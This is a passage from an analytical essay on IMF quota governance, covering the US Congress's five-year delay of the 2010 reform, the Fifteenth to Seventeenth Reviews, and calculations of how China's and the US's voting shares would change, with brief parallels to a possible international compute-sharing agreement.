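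The wait also delayed the next round of reform. The Governors had wanted the Fifteenth Review to be finished by January 2014, nearly two years before the legal deadline, and to shift quota shares further towards dynamic economies. The Executive Board postponed the start of the work, hoping this would help the 2010 package through. The Board missed the January 2014 date, a second date in January 2015, and then the Articles' deadline of 15 December 2015, which fell three days before Congress voted. The next target was the annual meetings of 2017, according to the IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas*. China and the other underrepresented members thus lost most of a second review period to the five-year delay in the 2010 reform.

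### What Congress got in return

The House passed the bill by 316 votes to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33, according to the Bretton Woods Committee (2015), a group that supports the IMF. The votes are weak evidence of support for the reform, because the bill also funded the federal government for a year. The bill let the US governor accept the amendment and consent to a quota increase of about SDR 40.9 billion.

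In exchange, the administration accepted several conditions:

- The Treasury had to certify that it had taken "all necessary steps" to seek the end of the IMF's "systemic exemption" before any money could move from the NAB to the quota.
- US participation in the NAB would end in December 2022 unless Congress renewed it.
- The US director at the IMF had to consult Congress before approving unusually large loans, and the Treasury had to justify each one in a report.
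- The Treasury also had to report on the IMF's policies every year, and the Congressional Budget Office had to study how the budget should count contributions to the IMF.

Of Congress's conditions, repeal of the systemic exemption mattered most to other countries. The IMF had introduced the exemption in 2010 so that it could lend to Greece. It allowed very large loans to a country whose debt might prove unsustainable, if refusing could seriously damage other economies. The Executive Board repealed it in January 2016, with active American support. Congress had obtained a change in the rules under which all 188 members could borrow, in return for consenting to the quota of one member, the United States.

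The other members had to give up little they wanted to keep. IMF staff already supported ending the exemption. A commentator in the Council on Foreign Relations' *IMF reform moves forward* had favoured keeping it, but still considered its loss a small concession. The Center for Global Development's *For the IMF Package in the Omnibus Budget, a Sigh of Relief* (2015) pointed out that Congress had left the administration free to negotiate what would replace it. It also argued that five years of inaction had harmed American influence far more than the conditions would.

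Congress had attached conditions to quota increases before. When it funded the 1980 increase, it declared that the Palestine Liberation Organization should not become a member or observer of the IMF, and threatened a "serious diminution" of American support if it did. The Governors approved the Eleventh Review in January 1998, but Congress held up the US increase until October, and the 85 percent consent threshold meant that the other members had to wait too. Congress finally approved the money in a large spending act for fiscal 1999. The act also required reports that the Treasury was still producing eighteen years later, according to the U.S. Treasury's *2016 Legislative Mandates Report* (2016).

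Congress acted faster on the 2008 reform package. In June 2009, about fourteen months after the Governors had approved it, Congress accepted the amendments and authorised a larger US quota in the same act. The financial crisis was then at its height, and the president's party controlled both chambers. By January 2011 Republicans had a majority in the House and the worst of the crisis had passed. It is hard to tell which of these changes mattered more.

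### Two American vetoes

The United States therefore had two vetoes over the 2010 reform, one held by the administration and the other by Congress. The administration used its veto during the negotiations, when it threatened to shrink the Executive Board. Other governments could respond to that threat with an offer, and the Europeans did.

Congress acted only after the negotiations were over. The other IMF members had already made their concessions and could not offer Congress anything more without reopening the deal among themselves. Congress could block the reform by doing nothing. The two American parties negotiated the terms on which Congress finally agreed, without the participation of any other IMF member.

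Congress also lost very little by waiting. Unlike in 1980, the other members could not go ahead alone, and while Congress waited, the United States kept a slightly larger voting share than the reform would give it. This counts against Barry Newman's 1997 argument that a high threshold would put pressure on Congress, though the party politics of the time may explain as much of the wait as the threshold does.

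A compute agreement that needed national legislatures to approve each new set of quotas would presumably run the same risk. A government could negotiate in good faith, vote for the new shares and still fail to get its legislature to approve them.

### Did the delay create the new development banks?

While the reform was pending, China and other emerging economies set up two new lenders. The BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) founded the New Development Bank in July 2014. China led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in January 2016.

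Accounts from the time differ on how far the delay in Congress led emerging economies to set up their own banks. The Jordan Times reported that the long stall led the BRICS to set up theirs. The Bretton Woods Project's *Developing countries seek to bypass stalled IMF and World Bank reform* (2015) said only that the deadlock had contributed to it. The Gulf Times' *Congress approves IMF change in favour of emerging markets* said the delay "may have helped push" China to establish the AIIB. Jack Lew, the US Treasury secretary, told a House committee in March 2015 that emerging economies were looking elsewhere partly because the United States had stalled the reform. He was asking Congress to pass it, so he had good reason to stress the harm of delay.

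The dates partly support the claim. Xi Jinping, China's president, proposed the AIIB in October 2013, a year after the reform should have taken effect. The BRICS leaders signed the agreement for their bank when the reform was almost two years late, but they had first discussed the idea at a summit in New Delhi in March 2012, seven months before the reform was due. They were already complaining about the slow pace of change at the IMF, so frustration may have played a part from the beginning, but the missed deadline could not have prompted the idea.

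The two banks also differ from the IMF in making long-term loans for infrastructure such as railways and power stations. A larger IMF quota would not have met Asia's demand for infrastructure, or given China a use for its large reserves and work abroad for its construction companies. China also objected to its share of votes at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, which compete much more closely with the AIIB, and Congress could not have resolved that by approving the IMF reform.

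The BRICS created one direct alternative to the IMF, a $100 billion pool of reserves from which members can borrow in a crisis. But a member can draw only 30 percent of its maximum unless it has an IMF programme. The five governments would probably not have made most of their emergency money depend on the IMF if they had wanted to replace it. China's central bank welcomed the vote in Congress and promised to keep working with other members on quota reform.

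The delay probably made the new banks easier to justify and may have sped up their creation, but it was unlikely to be the main reason for them. Even if Congress had acted by October 2012, China would have had 6.39 percent of IMF quotas but 12.7 percent of world GDP a year later. It would still have had good reason to want a bank in which it held the largest vote.

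## The Fifteenth and Sixteenth Reviews: no increase, then the same increase for all

Neither of the two reviews that followed the 2010 reform changed any member's quota share. The Fifteenth Review ended in February 2020 without raising any quota. The Sixteenth ended in December 2023 with a 50 percent quota increase for every member, but as of October 2026 that increase still needed approval from the US Congress.

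### Why the Fifteenth Review raised no quotas

The Fifteenth Review was already overdue when Congress passed the 2010 reform. The new target was the 2017 annual meetings, but the Governors later postponed it to the spring meetings of 2019, or to that October's annual meetings at the latest. Ministers settled the outcome at the October meetings, and the Governors closed the review in February 2020, more than four years late.

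The United States was the main obstacle. David Malpass, the senior Treasury official for international affairs, told a House subcommittee in December 2018 that the administration opposed any change in quotas because the IMF already had ample resources.

Malpass was arguing about the size of the IMF, but without new quotas, members' shares could not be realigned. A government that wanted a small IMF and one that wanted to keep China's share at 6.4 percent would both have refused an increase, so the refusal is not evidence of which aim mattered more to the US government.

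The Governors' resolution closing the Fifteenth Review set a deadline of 15 December 2023 for the Sixteenth and asked the Executive Board to keep working on a new formula, according to the IMF. The Governors also wrote that they expected any adjustment to raise the shares of dynamic economies, and probably those of emerging and developing countries as a whole. The extra three years shortened the time for the Seventeenth Review, because its legal deadline stayed at 15 December 2025.

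### How borrowing took the place of quotas

The IMF kept its lending power without a quota increase. In December 2019 its staff proposed doubling the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a set of credit lines from members, and in January 2021 the NAB rose from SDR 182 billion to SDR 364 billion. Bilateral loans from individual members shrank at the same time, so the IMF's total resources hardly changed. Congress authorised the American part of the NAB increase in its emergency pandemic law in March 2020, less than four months after the staff proposal. It had taken five years to approve the 2010 quotas, though the pandemic explains some of the difference.

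If members had raised the same SDR 182 billion through quotas, total quotas would have grown by about 38 percent. Distributing that increase by calculated shares would have closed about 28 percent of every member's gap. The credit lines did not close any of these gaps, because lending through the NAB brings no votes.

Borrowing weakens the pressure to revise shares because it lets governments fix a shortage of money without changing them. To raise quotas, members have to agree on a distribution, and some usually lose voting share. A NAB lender agrees only to its own credit line, and nobody loses voting share. Countries that may need loans get a well-funded IMF, and overrepresented members keep their shares. Only the underrepresented members still have a complaint, and they have lost the chance to press it when the others most needed their agreement.

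The United States has a further reason to prefer the NAB, which is its veto over the use of that money.

China lends a good deal on these terms. It provides 8.70 percent of the NAB, and its central bank has promised a bilateral loan of SDR 15.6 billion, or 10.91 percent of all such loans, according to the IMF's figures for October 2025. Including its quota, China has committed about SDR 78 billion, but only the SDR 30.5 billion in its quota earns votes. Japan has committed even more in loans. It is the largest NAB lender, with 18.39 percent, almost three times its quota share.

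Saudi Arabia got better terms in 1981, when the IMF agreed in principle to borrow from it and to increase its quota at about the same time. China could presumably have asked for the same in 2019, but refusing to lend would have hurt the countries that borrow from the IMF more than it hurt the United States.

Some compute agreements might have a similar outlet if they let states rent capacity from one another outside their quotas. A state short of compute could then get more without renegotiating the shares. The largest holders would probably favour this arrangement, which would also leave renters dependent on them.

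However, the IMF's borrowing agreements were temporary, which put some pressure back on the members. In late 2023 the IMF had bilateral loan agreements with 42 lenders, worth SDR 141 billion. They were due to expire at the end of the year, or a year later if the lenders agreed. Without a replacement, the IMF's lending capacity would have dropped.

### The decision of December 2023

The Sixteenth Review replaced those loans with quotas. Under the resolution, total quotas would rise by SDR 238.6 billion, from about SDR 477 billion to SDR 715.7 billion. (Members have paid quotas of about SDR 476 billion, because two members never took up their 2010 increases.) The bilateral loans would end and the NAB would shrink. The IMF's lending capacity would stay roughly constant, but quotas would supply about 67 percent of it instead of 44 percent.

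Nearly 93 percent of the vote was in favour of the decision, even though the Governors had said in 2020 that they expected dynamic economies to gain share and none did.

The staff explained that members still disagreed too much about the formula and about how far shares should move. When the Executive Board sent the proposal to the Governors, the IMF acknowledged that many members would have supported a realignment at the same time, but their support was not enough under an 85 percent rule. Only an equal percentage increase lowers nobody's share, so it is the natural fallback when any large group of losers could block a proposal.

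In return, the members who wanted a realignment got a promise of further work. The Governors asked the Executive Board to develop "possible approaches" to realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025 as part of the Seventeenth Review.

### If the new quotas had followed the formula

The alternative was to distribute the whole increase by calculated shares. For a member with an actual share s and a calculated share c, a selective increase of 50 percent gives a new share of

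(s + 0.5c) / 1.5

For China, with 6.40 percent of quotas and a calculated share of 14.61 percent, that is (6.40 + 7.305) / 1.5, or 9.14 percent.

Quota shares determine 94.498 percent of all votes. The other 5.502 percent are basic votes, split equally among the 191 members, so each member gets about 0.03 percent of the total. With a quota share of 9.14 percent, China would therefore have had a voting share of 0.94498 × 9.14 + 0.03, or about 8.66 percent.

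| Member | Quota share now | Calculated share | Quota share after selective increase | Voting share now | Voting share after selective increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.43 | 14.78 | 16.55 | 16.49 | 15.67 |
| China | 6.40 | 14.61 | 9.14 | 6.08 | 8.66 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 4.34 | 5.76 | 6.14 | 5.47 |

(All figures are percentages.)

The United States would have kept its veto, which requires more than 15 percent of the votes, but its share would have fallen from 16.49 percent to 15.67 percent. China would have moved well ahead of Japan into second place, but only a third of its gap would have closed.

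China's quota would have grown by SDR 34.9 billion instead of SDR 15.2 billion, the US quota by SDR 35.3 billion instead of SDR 41.5 billion, and Japan's by SDR 10.4 billion instead of SDR 15.4 billion. The United States would have kept its veto and committed less money.

Protecting the veto was therefore not a good reason for the US to refuse a selective increase in 2023, though it might have been a reason to refuse the principle of selective increases. If calculated shares stayed the same and members repeated the increase, the US voting share would fall to 15.1 percent after the second round and 14.7 percent after the third. A US government that expected China's calculated share to keep rising could expect to lose the veto sooner.

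Several other groups had reason to prefer an equal increase. European members are overrepresented as a group, and so is sub-Saharan Africa, whose share would have fallen from 3.53 to about 3.26 percent. Members could have added a guarantee for the poorest countries, as they did in 2010, but other countries would then have had to give up more.

### Money first, shares later

The best case for the equal increase is that the likely alternative was no increase, as in the Fifteenth Review. The members had tried for three years to agree on a formula and failed. If supporters of realignment had held out, lenders would have either renewed the bilateral loans or let them expire, and China would have gained no votes either way. IMF staff also thought that any agreement would show that the members could still act together as divisions between them grew.

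An equal increase would also raise every member's normal borrowing limit by half, unless the Board lowers the limits relative to quotas as it did in 2016.

However, after an equal increase, changing the distribution of quotas takes a larger selective increase. Closing a third of every gap in 2023 would have taken SDR 239 billion in new selective quotas. Once the equal increase of 50 percent is in force, the same step will take SDR 358 billion. Each amount is half of total quotas at the time. China's shortfall against the formula stays at 8.2 percentage points but grows from about SDR 39 billion to SDR 59 billion.

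In 2023, as in 2010, the members agreed to replace borrowed money with quotas, this time SDR 141 billion in bilateral loans and part of the New Arrangements to Borrow. They didn't use this conversion to change shares, and they can't convert the same money again.

Members could still convert the rest of the NAB into quotas. After the planned cut, it would total about SDR 305 billion, enough to raise the new quota total by around 43 percent without giving the IMF more to lend. Distributing all of it by calculated shares would close about 30 percent of the gap between each member's actual and calculated quota shares. But the United States would have to give up some of its share and its veto over the use of the remaining NAB money, and it has shown no sign of wanting to do either.

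The promise of work by June 2025 did little to make up for leaving the shares unchanged. IMF staff listed the unchanged shares as a risk to the Fund's reputation and argued that a clear deadline would reduce that risk. But the Fifteenth Review had ended with no increase, so a deadline alone should not have reassured anyone. The resolution also asked only for approaches to changing the shares, which the Board could deliver without changing any member's votes.

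The underrepresented members still accepted the deal, and by October 2025 China, India, South Korea and Turkey had all consented to their increases. Refusing would have gained them nothing, because a member that declines its increase while others accept theirs loses share.

### What the increase would cost the United States

The new quotas would increase the United States' total financial commitment to the IMF, even though lower borrowing offsets the higher quotas across all members combined. The United States has no bilateral loan agreement with the IMF to cancel, and its NAB credit line would shrink by much less than its quota would grow.

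The table compares it with the two next-largest members, in billions of SDRs. The NAB figures for Japan and China assume that all lenders cut their credit lines in the same proportion, as the Governors broadly asked.

| Change in commitment | United States | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | +41.5 | +15.4 | +15.2 |
| NAB | −9.2 | about −10.9 | about −5.2 |
| Bilateral loan | none | −19.0 | −15.6 |
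| Total | +32.3 | about −14.5 | about −5.6 |

The total US commitment would rise by around $43 billion at December 2023 exchange rates, while Japan's and China's would fall. The cut in the US commitment to the NAB would cover less than a quarter of the US quota increase. The Reuters reporters Lawder and Shalal described the change as largely a transfer of US funds from the NAB to the quota, which was true of the 2010 reform but not of this one.

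The United States is putting more money at the IMF's disposal, and a member of Congress who asks would have to be told so. The money is committed, not spent, and the Treasury considers the whole operation an exchange of assets with no cost to the budget.

### Another wait for Congress

An increase that kept every share the same should have been easier for Congress to accept than the 2010 reform, because the United States would keep its veto and China's share would not rise. Janet Yellen supported the increase as Treasury secretary under President Biden, and her successor, Scott Bessent, has supported it under President Trump.

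The Trump administration asked Congress for the quota increase in its budget for fiscal 2026. The spending bill that passed in early March 2026 left it out. Debevoise and Bombassaro, in *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions*, blame this largely on a dispute over accounting. The Congressional Budget Office, the White House budget office and the Treasury each estimate the cost of US participation in the IMF differently, and a higher estimate leaves less room in a spending bill for other programs.

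Lawder and Shalal report that some Republicans object for a more political reason: they think the deal favours China, because the members also agreed to work on realigning shares later. If that view carried weight, a single paragraph about future shares was enough to endanger an increase that left all shares unchanged. The two explanations can both be true, since opponents with a political objection can also cite the estimated cost as a respectable reason to refuse.

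In the spring, the Congressional Budget Office published a lower estimate of the cost, and in April the administration repeated its request in its fiscal 2027 budget. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said that month that she was optimistic about approval in 2026.

French Hill (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, tried another route in June. Hill, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, offered the authorisation as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would let the US governor consent to a quota increase of SDR 41.5 billion and would end SDR 9.2 billion of American lending authority under the NAB. It also came with conditions:

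- The United States would have to oppose a larger weight for China's currency in the basket that determines the value of the SDR. The Treasury could lift this by reporting, among other things, that China had not recently manipulated its exchange rate and was cooperating on debt relief for poor countries.
- The president could support new issues of SDRs without a vote in Congress only up to half of the US quota in any eight years. The present limit is the whole US quota in each five-year period.
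- American officials would have to press China for better data on its foreign lending and its external accounts.
- They would also have to oppose exchanges of SDRs that benefit governments the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism.

None of these conditions concerns quota shares, but some would affect the whole membership, as in 2015. When the IMF issued about SDR 456 billion in 2021, the United States received nearly SDR 80 billion, just within the present limit. Hill's limit would be about SDR 62 billion, even counting the larger quota. A general issue of SDRs needs 85 percent of the votes, which can't be reached without the United States, so every other member would have to wait for Congress to approve another issue as large as the one in 2021.

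Offering an amendment is a small step, since the House Rules Committee numbered the proposed amendments to this bill past 1,300 and let only a selected list reach the floor. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. The two chambers still had to agree on a common text. Even if Hill's amendment became law, the consent it authorises would depend on a separate spending act.

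Bessent told the IMF's October 2026 meetings that the administration was still working to secure approval from Congress and that the IMF had sufficient resources, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). These statements can both be true because the increase mainly replaces loans to the IMF, but the second does little to encourage Congress to act quickly.

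### Four extensions

The Executive Board has moved the deadline for consent four times, by six months each, from 15 November 2024 to 15 November 2026. At least two of these extensions went to the directors under a procedure that lets a decision pass without a meeting if nobody objects.

Most of the consents arrived during the first extension. The IMF reported that 42 members with 36.65 percent of quotas had consented by 31 October 2024, and 109 members with 70.22 percent by 1 May 2025 (IMF 2025). Over the next six months, the consenting members' share of quotas rose by 2.56 percentage points.

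With a threshold of 70 percent, which IMF staff had proposed in 1990, the members would have met the condition on quotas by May 2025. If the increases had gone ahead then without the United States, its quota share would have fallen to about 12.9 percent and its voting share to 12.2 percent, and it would have lost its veto until Congress acted. Congress faced a similar prospect in 1980, and the United States consented within weeks. Under the 85 percent threshold, the United States keeps its quota share, voting share and veto while Congress waits.

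The increases also depend on consent to the cut in the NAB from lenders with at least 90 percent of the credit lines. The Board chose this threshold so that one or two slow lenders could not hold up everyone else, but a lender with more than 10 percent can still block the cut. Only Japan and the United States have that much. Japan and 37 other lenders, which together have 83.90 percent, have consented. The United States has about 15.5 percent, so the cut can't go ahead without it either.

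The IMF's borrowing has again made the delay easier to tolerate. By October 2025, 36 of the 42 bilateral lenders had extended their loans, and the IMF's lending capacity was only about 2 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Georgieva wanted the quota increase to make the Fund's resources look "scary" to any future crisis, but she conceded in April 2026 that "it is not like we run out of money". The extensions protect countries that borrow from the Fund and also spare Congress the blame for a shortage.

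In early December 2026, it was still unclear what the Board had done when the latest deadline arrived. The IMF does not always publish these decisions quickly, and its paper on the first extension came out four months after the directors considered it. A fifth extension seems most likely, because it takes only a majority of the votes cast and the Board has been extending the deadline for the 2010 increases since 2011.

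The next date that could put real pressure on the members is 31 December 2027, when 29 of the 36 extended loans expire even if the quota increase is not yet in force.

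## The Seventeenth Review: principles without numbers

When the Governors approved the equal increase of December 2023, they gave the Executive Board until June 2025 to develop approaches to realignment, including a new formula. The Board missed that date, and in April 2026 the members agreed instead on eight general principles, with no formula, no target for any member's share and no timetable.

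### How a formula became a set of principles

In October 2024 the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers and central bank governors who guide the IMF's work, repeated the promise of "possible approaches" by June 2025, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2024). The G-24 (2024) also stressed the importance of meeting that deadline and called the review crucial to the IMF's legitimacy.

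The change came with the Diriyah Declaration in April 2025, two months before the deadline. Under the declaration, members would work towards consensus in stages, and the Board would first write general principles by the spring of 2026. Later that year, G20 finance ministers agreed that consensus on quotas "will require progress in stages", the Mail & Guardian reported. In October the G-24 noted the delay but supported the declaration, according to the IMF's summary in the G-24's *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2025).

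The Seventeenth Review's legal deadline of 15 December 2025 passed while members were still drafting principles. According to Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques in *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, the review should now end in 2028, five years after the Sixteenth closed.

The Board considered the finished text on 6 April 2026, and the IMFC endorsed it on 17 April as "a significant collective achievement". Members adopted the principles unanimously, according to the press briefing carried by The NewsMarket. Unanimity gives the text some weight, since both the United States and China accepted it. It probably also explains why the text is so vague, because any figure would have led some member to object.

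### A formula that members no longer agree on

In the preamble, members restated the four criteria behind the 2008 formula. The formula should be simple and transparent, fit the several roles of quotas, produce results broadly acceptable to the membership, and be workable with timely, good data. Members admitted that "views differ at this time" on whether the formula still meets all four, and said they had agreed to work on a new one.

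They did not identify the criterion in dispute. My guess is broad acceptability, if only because the 2008 formula is unchanged but now produces different results. Setting shares entirely by the formula would now end the American veto. It would also shrink the shares of many poor countries, so the disagreement is not just between the United States and China.

Acceptability is a problematic criterion because any government that dislikes its own result can say the formula has failed. Members kept all four criteria for the next formula, so governments will be able to raise the same objection again.

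The disagreement also leaves members without a shared measure of how far each country is from its proper share. They wrote in principle 5 that realignment should "reduce representation gaps". China's gap would shrink if members raised its quota share, but also if they adopted a formula that gave it a smaller calculated share, and nothing in the text rules that out.

### Principle 5 and the meaning of "excessive change"

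Principle 5, on how to adjust quotas, covers most of what members disagree about. Under it, changes in shares should "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy". This helps China most, then India and other economies that have outgrown their quotas. The principle doesn't specify how to measure a country's position, and the choice between market exchange rates and PPP matters far more to India than to China.

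Members may also consider other factors they find relevant besides the formula, so a government can accept a new formula and still argue against following it. This discretion can also help underrepresented countries, as it did in 2008, when a special minimum raised India above its calculated share.

The promise to protect the quota shares of the poorest members is the clearest gain for low-income countries, but "poorest" is undefined, and it is unclear whether each country keeps its share or only the group does. In 2010 the Board protected the group's combined voting share. The new promise covers quota shares, which is better for countries that expect to borrow, because members could not satisfy it just by handing out more basic votes. Under the present formula, the poorest quarter of members would together lose about 0.6 percentage points of all quotas, which the rest of the membership could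 easily make up.

Members also agreed to avoid "excessive change", up or down, in any member's share in a single review. This mostly helps overrepresented members. How much it helps them depends on the size of the limit, which nobody has specified, and on whether members measure the change in percentage points or as a proportion of the existing share. The table applies four possible limits to China, which has 6.40 percent of quotas and a calculated share of 14.61 percent. It assumes that China's calculated share stays constant and that quotas grow enough in each review for China to receive the maximum increase.

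| Limit on change in one review | China's highest share after one review (percent) | Reviews needed to reach 14.61 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 7.4 | 9 |
| 2.4 percentage points (China's gain in 2010) | 8.8 | 4 |
| 10 percent of the present share | 7.0 | 9 |
| 60 percent of the present share (China's proportional gain in 2010) | 10.2 | 2 |

With a review every five years, nine reviews would take 45 years and two would take ten. Governments could cite China's gain in 2010 to justify either the second row or the fourth, so even those that agreed to treat 2010 as the precedent could disagree widely. A fully selective increase of 50 percent would give China 2.7 points, slightly more than the second row's limit.

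There is a reasonable case for some limit. A government has to explain a loss of rank at home, and it may block the whole review if its loss is large. Full alignment would cut the United States' share by about 15 percent and Japan's by a third. But the consent rule and the 85 percent majority already protect members against sudden change. After two reviews in which no share moved, too little change seems a more likely failure than too much.

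The protections in principle 5 can also conflict with each other. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques suggest that members could raise basic votes and give China an ad hoc increase at the same time. By my arithmetic, raising China to its full calculated share would add about 9.6 percent to total quotas, or SDR 46 billion. The United States would keep its veto with around 15.05 percent of the votes, which would leave almost no room for more basic votes. But China's share would more than double in one review, and every other member's quota share, including the poorest members', would shrink by nearly 9 percent. Members would have to give China a smaller increase or compensate the poorest members with extra quotas.

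### Responsibilities, consent and the place for talks

Under principle 2, voice at the IMF brings "both rights and responsibilities", including effective support for the Fund and its purposes. This helps governments that lend to the IMF beyond their quotas. Members also noted in the preamble that voluntary contributions play a role in the Fund's finances. Japan, the largest lender under the NAB, could therefore argue that its loans should count in its favour when members divide up quotas. China lends too, but Japan would gain far more because its NAB credit line is more than twice as large. Members did not define how much voice a given amount of support should earn.

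The reference to the IMF's purposes could easily be used to argue that a country with distortive policies has a weaker claim to more votes. In October 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the IMF was founded to prevent such policies, by which he meant non-market practices and exchange rates that drive global imbalances. He did not connect this to quotas. If the argument were made, China could reply that a member that has held up everyone's quota increase since 2023 is not giving the Fund much effective support either.

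Principle 8 supports China's side of that exchange. Under it, all members should carry out commitments from completed reviews "in a timely manner". The countries waiting for the 2023 increase can quote this to Washington, but it has no deadline or penalty. The US administration can also fairly answer that it has asked Congress for the money and cannot pass the law itself. A stronger version would let the next increase take effect without the largest member's consent, as in 1980, but the United States could vote that down. The June 2025 deadline was also a commitment from a completed review, and the Board had missed it by ten months when members adopted principle 8.

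Two less noticed principles matter for tactics. Principle 4 says discussions should stay "firmly anchored in IMF governing bodies". Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques advise developing countries to press their case at the United Nations and in the G20, which settled the terms of the 2010 reform. Keeping the talks inside the IMF favours countries with many votes there, although small countries outside the G20 may prefer it too. Principle 6 makes the Executive Board of 2025 the "baseline reference" for any change in its size or make-up. This protects the seat sub-Saharan Africa had just gained and gives European governments an argument for keeping theirs.

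### What governments are asking for

The United States has put two conditions on any realignment. In April 2026, Bessent wrote in *Statement by Mr. Bessent* that future reviews must rest on "resource adequacy needs", meaning that the IMF must need the money, and that any change in shares must be based on a new formula. He accepted that shareholding should reflect members' position in the world economy. According to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, he repeated all this in October and cited the Diriyah principles in support of the resource test.

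The principles support him only in part. Members wrote that a general review is an opportunity to examine both whether resources are adequate and how shares are distributed, but did not make one depend on the other. If the US government still considers the IMF's resources sufficient in 2028, as Bessent did in October, it can refuse an increase without discussing shares, much as it did in the Fifteenth Review.

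Each American condition is defensible on its own. Quotas are the IMF's main source of money, so it is prudent to ask whether it needs more before raising them. India, too, objected in 2006 to a distribution based on a formula it thought badly flawed. The combination concerns me because it gives a government that dislikes the likely result two separate points at which to stop the process.

China also wants a new formula, but with dates for agreeing on it. At the IMFC's meeting in Bangkok in October 2026, Pan Gongsheng, the governor of its central bank, called for members to agree on a formula as soon as possible, set a clear timetable and roadmap, and adjust shares meaningfully and in good time. He also urged the countries that had not yet approved the 2023 increase to do so, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*, which carried the central bank's account. China would gain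 a lot from the present formula. It probably supports a new one because the United States will not accept the present one.

The BRICS finance ministers had taken a common position on quotas for the first time in July 2025. They proposed a formula based on GDP, purchasing power parity and the relative value of currencies, according to VOV World. In September 2026 they asked for approaches to "meaningful quota realignment" at the earliest opportunity, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs* (2026). They also said that voluntary contributions should not influence quotas, seats or votes, which reads like a direct answer to the lenders' interpretation of principle 2. Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) quotes a statement in which the ministers called reform "a consistent BRICS priority",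 but they didn't give a number for it.

The group now also includes Indonesia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Ethiopia. Its members together hold nearly 17 percent of the votes, enough to block another equal increase. They could threaten to block one, but I doubt they would do so lightly, since several of them may need to borrow, and China and India both consented to the equal increase of 2023.

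The G-24 represents a wider range of developing countries, some of which would lose share to China. In 2024 it asked for a realignment to reflect economic weight and strengthen the voice of emerging and developing countries. These aims overlap less than they used to because China accounts for so much of the growth in economic weight. By October 2026 the G-24 wanted protection for small members, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026). Many small members are not among the poorest, so protecting them could require more of the large members than principle 5 does.

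European governments have the most to lose as a group. The present formula, applied in full, would cut the combined quota share of the euro area and Britain by about a sixth. The European Union would still have enough votes to block a proposal, so its governments stand to lose rank and influence on the Board. European governments have nonetheless joined in collective statements accepting the direction of change. In October 2025 the IMFC recognised that realignment should "aim at better reflecting" members' positions in the world economy while protecting the poorest (Ministry of Finance, Japan, 2025). European governments can defend their shares without opposing that aim, by asking for a formula that gives trade a large weight or for a strict reading of "excessive change".

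The IMFC, the G20 and the BRICS have all promised to protect the poorest members' shares. These countries have little power to enforce the promise, and their needs differ from those of the large emerging economies. For Ethiopia, a bigger quota matters at least as much for borrowing and SDRs as for its tiny share of votes. The Rio Times reported that the IMF was exploring a formula that could raise Ethiopia's share rather than only protect it.

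### Progress or delay

The main argument for calling the principles progress is that a US administration suspicious of much of the IMF's work agreed in writing that realignment should reduce representation gaps and that members should develop a new formula. Settling the general aims first may also make it harder for governments to reopen them later. The G-24, which had insisted on the June 2025 deadline, decided the slower route was worth supporting.

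I find the case for delay stronger, mainly because members have agreed on principles before without agreeing on much else. In January 2013 the Board reaffirmed the four criteria for the quota formula, and more than thirteen years later the formula has not changed. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) pointed out at the time of the Diriyah Declaration that members were putting off a commitment they had repeated only six months earlier. They also finally produced much less than they had promised.

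The text is even a little weaker on the direction of change than the Governors' 2020 resolution, because it no longer names dynamic economies or emerging and developing countries as the likely gainers. The earlier wording produced no realignment, so its loss may not matter much.

Members have been more specific when they were close to a deal. Ministers set numerical targets in 1975, for the oil exporters, and again in 2009, and a realignment followed both times. The targets may have reflected existing agreement among governments more than they caused the realignments, but even then their absence now is a bad sign for another realignment.

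The World Bank's shareholding review is a discouraging comparison. It reached much the same point in the same month, when a document before the Bank's ministers reported too little support for issuing new shares, as in 2020. The Bank's directors would consider how to prepare better for the next review, in 2030, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026).

Time is not yet the main obstacle. After the Singapore vote of 2006, members took about eighteen months to agree on the present formula, and the Seventeenth Review has about two years left. If the principles are a real first stage, I would expect the Board to publish a formula with actual weights by the end of 2027, or at least a short list that the United States and China are both willing to discuss. Even a low figure for "excessive change" would be good evidence, because governments would then be bargaining over how far shares should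 move. An American statement that the IMF needs larger quotas would also be good evidence. A more detailed set of principles, or another request for the Board to develop approaches, would suggest that the principles are not a real first stage.

The simplest test of the principles, when the review ends, is whether any part of the quota increase is selective or ad hoc. A small realignment would show that the principles had some effect, though a gain of only half a percentage point for China would be hard to call meaningful. No increase, or a second one in proportion to existing quotas, would confirm that the principles had mostly delayed realignment, to the benefit of members who prefer the present shares.

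The Seventeenth Review can legally conclude before Congress approves the 2023 increase agreed under the Sixteenth. The Articles contain no condition against it, and the Governors closed the Fifteenth Review while two members had still not taken up their 2010 quotas. The Bretton Woods Project says that the Seventeenth cannot conclude first, and in practice that may turn out to be right. The Board delayed the Fifteenth Review for the sake of the 2010 package, and other governments have little reason to make concessions for a new increase while Congress has not approved the last one. If members wait until December 2028 to vote, they will do so about five weeks after a US presidential election, and a new Congress would have to decide whether to consent.

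## What moved shares and what did not

IMF members changed quota shares in seven of the nine decisions below and left them all unchanged in the two most recent. No member lost the power to block in any of the nine.

| Decision | Agreed | In force | Growth of total quotas (percent) | Share moved (percentage points) | Blocking power lost? | What drove or stopped the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
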